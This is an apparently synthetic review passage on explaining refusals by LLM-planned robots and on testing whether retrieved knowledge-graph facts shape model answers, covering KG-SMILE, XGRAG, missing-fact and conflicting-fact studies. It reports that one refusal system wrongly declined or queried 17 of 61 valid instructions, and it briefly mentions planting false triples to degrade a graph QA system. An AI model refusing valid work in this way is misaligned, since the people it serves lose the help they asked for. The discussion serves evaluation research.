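A refusal needs an explanation more than most behaviour does, because the person has to know what to change. *Why the Robot Said No* (Sobczak and Kelesoglu, 2026) uses a knowledge graph to ground explanations of refusals by robots that plan with a language model. A related system in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) decides whether to refuse before any planning begins.

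A language model compares the instruction with a map of rooms and objects and gives three scores from 0 to 1. The score a measures how ambiguous the instruction is, m whether it mentions things missing from the map, and c whether it contradicts the map. "Go to the chair" is ambiguous in a flat with several chairs, "Go to the piano" names something missing, and a request for the fridge in the bedroom contradicts the map. Fixed rules then decide:

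- reject if m is above 0.80 or c is above 0.85
- otherwise ask for clarification if a is above 0.40
- otherwise compute R = 0.3a + 0.4m + 0.3c, then execute if R is at most 0.30, ask if it is at most 0.70, and reject if it is higher

The final rejection rule can never apply. An instruction that reaches it has a ≤ 0.40, m ≤ 0.80 and c ≤ 0.85, so R is at most 0.12 + 0.32 + 0.255 = 0.695. The robot can therefore explain every rejection by these rules with a specific reason, either something missing or a contradiction. That reason accurately reflects the rules, but the scores come from a language model, and there is no record of why it gave them.

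Sobczak and colleagues tested the system on 206 instructions for one simulated flat, using GPT-5.4-mini as the language model throughout. The system asked for clarification on 87.8% of ambiguous instructions, compared with 58.5% for the same planner without the scores and rules. It rejected 96.7% of contradictory instructions, compared with 86.7%, a difference of three instructions. But it rejected fewer requests for missing objects, 82.5% against 92.5%, and wrongly declined or queried 17 of 61 valid multi-step instructions. In those cases, any reason the robot gave would have described a problem that didn't exist. The researchers scored only the decisions, not the messages that came with them.

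### Which study measured what

| Study | Understanding | Satisfaction | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues | readability formula only | not measured | word similarity to the narrative |
| Xu and colleagues | recall tests, 25 people | questionnaire, 11 people | recognition of the question, not the answers |
| Love and colleagues | not measured | not measured | 540 explanations checked against known causes |
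| Sobczak and colleagues | not measured | not measured | the decision, not the message |

Other work with people has the same gaps. AI4Society's *Generating Plan Explanations* describes a method that fills in sentence templates by querying a graph of a plan. People in a survey rated the explanations highly, but these ratings measure only satisfaction. *Explainable knowledge graph embedding* (Daruna, Das and Chernova, 2022) explains the predictions of embeddings, the technique behind the Alcalá lane-change predictor, and reports user studies with non-experts. Its explanations come from a decision tree that imitates the embedding around one prediction. A non-expert who understands the tree could still be wrong about the embedding wherever the two differ.

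The HEXAR explanations would suit a study of all three questions because each is already labelled true or false. Researchers could show people a mixture of true and false explanations, ask them to rate each one, and then ask what they would do next. Someone who understood the correct answer about the charger would unplug the robot, while someone who believed the false addition might rewrite the instruction. If people rated both answers equally highly, satisfaction surveys would not show whether a robot's explanations are true.

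## Testing whether the retrieved facts shaped the answer

Love and colleagues could mark HEXAR's explanations true or false because they had set up the cause of each situation. In ordinary use nobody knows the cause in advance, and the software can only list the triples it retrieved. That list shows what was in the prompt, but the model may have answered from its training or from the wording of the question.

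In experiments on text questions, language models sometimes answered correctly without all the relevant facts in the prompt. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, asked six commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions about Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. The models scored 0.627 with relevant triples in the prompt and 0.299 with no facts. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, tested a system without a graph when part of the required evidence was missing from the prompt. It answered 58.4% of one set of document questions correctly and none of another set.

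The direct way to find out whether a fact mattered is to change it and ask again.

### KG-SMILE on four triples

*Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE* (Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) automates this test. Its program deletes triples at random, has the model answer again, and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. Suppose a delivery robot's prompt holds four triples about two lifts, and the model answers, "Lift B, because lift A is out of service." The numbers in this table are invented.

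| Deleted triple | New answer | Similarity | Weight from single deletions | Weight after a double deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (lift A, serves, floor 2) | unchanged | 1.00 | 0 | 0.075 |
| (lift B, serves, floor 2) | "Probably lift B, because lift A is out of service." | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| (lift A, has status, out of service) | "Lift B, because it is working." | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| (lift B, has status, working) | unchanged | 1.00 | 0 | 0.15 |

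The program then fits a linear formula:

similarity = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄

Each x is 1 if its triple stays in the graph and 0 if it is deleted, and each β is the weight of that triple. With only the intact graph and the four single deletions, each weight equals the drop in similarity when its triple is deleted, and β₀ is 0.60.

If both status triples are deleted at once, the remaining triples don't favor either lift. The model answers "Lift A", with a similarity of 0.40, although the formula predicts 0.70. Either status triple alone was enough to lead the model to lift B, so deleting them one at a time hid the importance of lift B's status. Refitting the formula to all six runs, counted equally, raises the weight of lift B's status from 0 to 0.15. It also gives a weight of 0.075 to (lift A, serves, floor 2), even though deleting that triple changed nothing, because a linear formula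 can't represent "either of these two is enough".

KG-SMILE uses 20 altered graphs per question and weights them unequally. Methods of this kind normally give the most weight to the altered graphs closest to the original. The printed formula, exp(−C²/σ²), where C is the similarity between the altered graph and the original, gives those graphs the least weight. This may be a mistake in the paper and not in the code.

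### How good are KG-SMILE's weights?

The researchers tested KG-SMILE with GPT-3.5-turbo on ten questions about diabetes, using a small part of a medical knowledge graph.

KG-SMILE defines fidelity as how closely the fitted formula reproduces the measured similarities. It reports a perfect fit, with average errors of around 10⁻¹⁶, which is the size of a computer's rounding errors. A fit that good is a warning sign, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can match the runs it was fitted to and still be wrong. On the lift graph, a formula with five adjustable numbers fit the first five runs perfectly, but the sixth run showed that it was wrong. KG-SMILE's formulas probably had about as many adjustable numbers as runs. A proper test would be to predict the results of runs left out of the fit.

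To measure accuracy, the researchers marked the nodes that should matter for each question and checked whether KG-SMILE ranked them above the others. A score of 1 means it always did, and guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.878 at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next word, and 0.744 at temperature 1, which adds randomness. Two questions scored 0.5 even at temperature 0. The score measures how well the weights match an expert's expectations, so it would fall if the model used the wrong facts, even if KG-SMILE had identified those facts correctly.

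To measure stability, they added one triple to the graph and compared the explanations before and after on a scale where 1 means no change. They conclude that explanations are more stable at temperature 0, but the ten published values for each temperature average 0.91. At temperature 0, nine are 1.00 and one is 0.10. The low value may reflect correct behaviour, because the added triple gave a new answer to the question "What is insulin-like growth factor receptor binding associated with?"

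The faithfulness test is the weakest. The researchers correlated the accuracy scores with GPT-3.5-turbo's results on outside benchmarks, which has little to do with whether the weights identify the facts behind an answer. They report correlations of 0.933 and 0.070 for the two temperatures in the text, but 0.976 and 0.846 in the table.

### Removing nodes with XGRAG

*XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) skips the formula and scores each change separately. The program removes a node with all its links, removes a single link, or replaces a name with a synonym. It calculates the importance of the changed part as 1 minus the similarity between the old and new answers, then divides every importance score by the largest one.

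On the lift graph, removing the node "lift A" deletes two triples and might change the answer to "Lift B, because it is working", giving the node an importance of 0.30. Removing "lift B" might change the answer to "No lift is available", giving an importance of 0.80. Dividing both scores by the larger one gives 0.375 and 1.

Dividing by the largest importance always gives the top node a score of 1, however small its importance. If the model ignored the graph and the importances were 0.01 and 0.02, the scores would be 0.5 and 1, and a reader would see a "most influential" node that had almost no influence on the answer. Reporting the undivided importances would avoid this.

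Li and colleagues tested XGRAG on questions about stories and trivia, with five open models of up to eight billion parameters. They compared it with RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes words or sentences from retrieved text. Their F1 score measures how well the parts a method marks as important match a list of truly relevant parts.

| Method | What it removes | F1 | Precision in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
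| RAG-Ex | words | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| XGRAG | nodes | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| RAG-Ex | sentences | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| XGRAG | links | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The paper claims a win on every measure, but removing sentences beats removing links in the last column. Several other tests used a single story, "Goldilocks and the Three Bears". In one of them, F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.41 when the software stopped merging different names for the same thing. The score fell because, when a graph stores "lift B" and "elevator B" as separate nodes, removing one leaves the other, and both look unimportant.

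The larger problem is how Li and colleagues decided which parts of the graph were truly relevant. They chose the nodes and links that were most similar to the model's answer. If a model answered "Lift B" without using the retrieved facts, the node "lift B" would still count as relevant, and a method that correctly reported no influence would score lower. They acknowledge that similarity may bias the evaluation and propose human judgements. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) describes a related method for medical questions, which also removes whole paths and checks whether the model selects a different option.

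Both approaches are slow because the model must answer again after each change. KG-SMILE took 17 to 27 seconds for 20 altered graphs. That is fast enough for engineers investigating an incident but too slow for a passenger waiting for a reply.

### When a needed fact is missing

Canedo gave each question 50 triples, including the chain that leads to the answer, and then replaced all 50 with unrelated ones. The table shows F1 under two instructions.

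| Facts in the prompt | "Use only the provided facts" | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct triples | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Unrelated triples | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The scores in the top row aren't comparable with each other, because the two instructions produce differently formatted answers and the scoring is sensitive to format. In the right-hand column, the score drops by about 0.40 without the correct triples, and the remaining score comes from the model's memory. Canedo points out that a model has no such memory of a graph it never saw in training. A household robot's graph is an example, since no model has memorised where a family keeps its first-aid kit.

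The F1 score was also 0.068 lower with unrelated triples than with no facts, so the triples misled some models, although two of the six showed no such effect. F1 is zero for both "I don't know" and an invented answer, so the score alone can't distinguish them.

Which facts are missing matters more than how many. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) removed up to 30% of the links from the graphs supplied with 1,050 questions and compared 13 question-answering systems. A negative accuracy loss means that accuracy improved.

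| Links removed | F1 points lost, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| next to the answer | 10.3 to 21.3 |
| at random | 1.9 to 12.1 |
| most frequent relations first | −5.2 to 11.2 |
| around the things named in the question, away from the answer | −24.1 to 4.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B, which read the triples as plain text, had the largest drop in the top row, from 85.3 to 64.0. The drop was about twice as large for questions with several correct answers as for those with one. Questions with several answers matter for a robot asked to switch off every light.

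One of the 13 systems, *Generate-on-Graph* (2024), has the language model fill gaps in the graph with what it learned in training. It lost 19.8 points when links next to the answer were removed, compared with 11.4 and 11.6 for the two other systems that explore the graph step by step. It also lost the most of all 13 when links were removed at random. These tests used a seven-billion-parameter model, and a larger one may have learned more. Even with a larger model, the strategy is doubtful for a robot, because a model asked where a kit is would likely give the place where kits are usually kept.

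Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, deleted a fact only when the remaining facts still supported it. Most of the six systems they tested lost accuracy noticeably, and those trained on the graph lost less. In both failures they published, the system gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Asked who Ian Holm's spouse was, a system answered "Marriage", although it had retrieved the triple linking Holm to Penelope Wilton.

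Answering "unknown" would sometimes have been reasonable in this test. Under one rule, B is A's brother if A is a child's father and B is the child's uncle, but B could be the mother's brother. The benchmark accepts rules that hold in as few as 30% of the recorded cases, and it gives no credit for "unknown".

### When a fact contradicts the model's training

Canedo cites the clearest measurements, which come from earlier studies that all used text questions. In one study, models followed the retrieved text over their own knowledge about 60% of the time. In another, they relied on their own knowledge in over 80% of cases when the question concerned something well known. Planting false triples in a graph cut the F1 of RoG, a system that answers from graph paths, from 70% to 38%. None of these figures measures whether a model pointed out a contradiction.

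*TruthfulRAG* (2025) describes a way to detect such conflicts from the model's uncertainty. The software measures entropy without the retrieved path and again with it. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and grows as its probabilities spread out. Suppose a model is asked where a first-aid kit is and gives "bathroom" 90% and "garage" 10%, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits. If a retrieved triple places the kit in the garage and the model moves to 50% each, the entropy rises by 0.53 bits to 1 bit, which signals a conflict. The software then steers the model towards the retrieved facts.

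A rise in uncertainty shows that a fact is unexpected, not that it is false. If the kit has moved to the garage but the graph still places it on the bathroom shelf, the outdated fact matches what the model already predicts and does not raise uncertainty, while the correct new fact would.

A robot also has to combine retrieved facts with those its language model learned in training. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a test of this, using questions that change one fact and require the model to recall another, such as "If Osaka were in Korea, which currency would visitors need?" Similarly, a household robot's graph might record that a mug contains bleach but not that drinking bleach is dangerous, so the model would have to recall the danger.

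### When irrelevant facts come along

Canedo kept the chain of triples leading to the answer in the prompt and replaced about half of the 50 triples with triples from another question. F1 rose by 0.003, well within chance. Prompts of up to 200 triples made no measurable difference either. It therefore seems better to work on retrieving the needed fact than on removing harmless extras, at least for strong models and short answers.

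The MissDiag results partly agree. Removing links around the things named in the question changed the four plain language models' scores by at most three points. It raised one older graph model's score by 24.1 points, so the links had evidently been interfering with its answers.

Extra material may harm explanations more than short answers, because a long text can contain more false statements than a one-word answer. In HEXAR, extra material added false statements to the merged explanations.

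### Three remedies

One remedy is to let the model generate only paths that exist in the graph. Khan and colleagues describe a method, GCR, that stores these paths in a prefix tree, which lists the possible continuations of each beginning. At each step the model can generate only a word that continues a stored path. This rules out invented links, but it wouldn't have prevented either of the failures that Zhou and colleagues publish, because both wrong answers, "Marriage" and "Pace University", ended real paths. The path to "Marriage" ran from Ian Holm through a fellow award nominee to the type of that person's union. KLDrive's operators go further, since a program computes the answer from the graph.

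Another remedy Khan and colleagues list is to check each generated statement against the triples. This would probably have flagged GPT-4's claim, in the Alcalá samples, that a pedestrian had judged the distance to be safe. It would have missed the omitted kerb, because it checks only the statements the model generates. Like any check against a graph, it also accepts outdated facts and can reject true statements that the graph lacks. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a useful way to separate truth from support, which is to count how many links filled in by a model are correct and, separately, how many a source passage supports. The model that wrote a link never judges its support. The best evidence that checking helps a robot comes from the kitchen planners, whose programs test actions rather than sentences.

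The easiest remedy is to let the model answer "unknown". Canedo's table shows that models respond to this type of instruction, since those told to use only the provided facts largely stopped answering from memory when the prompt contained none. The instruction also kept them from using helpful general knowledge, such as the fact that bleach is dangerous. A prompt could instead allow general knowledge for judging a situation and forbid it for stating where things are, but none of these experiments tried that.

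Researchers also need to stop penalizing systems for declining to answer. KG-SMILE has an optional step that rewords a question several times and discards every reply of "I do not know". Ordinary accuracy also penalizes abstention, because it counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer. Suppose system A answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while system B answers 60, gets 50 right and declines the rest. A has the higher accuracy, 60% to 50%, but if each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, B has the higher score, 40 to 20.

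### Which tests have reached robots and vehicles

| Test | On text questions | On robots or vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Remove single facts to see which ones shaped an answer | KG-SMILE, XGRAG, *KGRAG-Ex* | none |
| Withhold needed facts | Canedo, Wang and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues | Schmidt and colleagues damaged scene graphs in a driving simulator; Nguyen and colleagues withheld camera views |
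| Supply a fact that contradicts training | the studies that Canedo cites | none directly; *GeoDrive-Bench* supplied inapplicable traffic rules |
| Add irrelevant material | Canedo | Xia and colleagues added random rules, and Jia and Li filler text, in driving simulators |
| Restrict answers to paths in the graph | GCR | none; KLDrive's operators, on recorded traffic, are the closest |
| Check each sentence against the triples | KGR, a method that Khan and colleagues list | none; the kitchen planners check actions |
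| Allow the system to decline | Canedo, indirectly | Nguyen and colleagues, on driving images; Sobczak and colleagues, in a simulated flat |

The tests in the right-hand column used simulators, recordings or camera images, and most measured driving or answers rather than explanations. HEXAR's 20 situations would be a good place to try the missing experiment, in which researchers remove a fact and see whether the explanation changes. For example, they could remove the fact that the robot is on its charger and ask again why it isn't moving. Because they know the true cause, they could also check whether KG-SMILE or XGRAG ranks that fact first, without having to use similarity to the answer as a stand-in for the truth.
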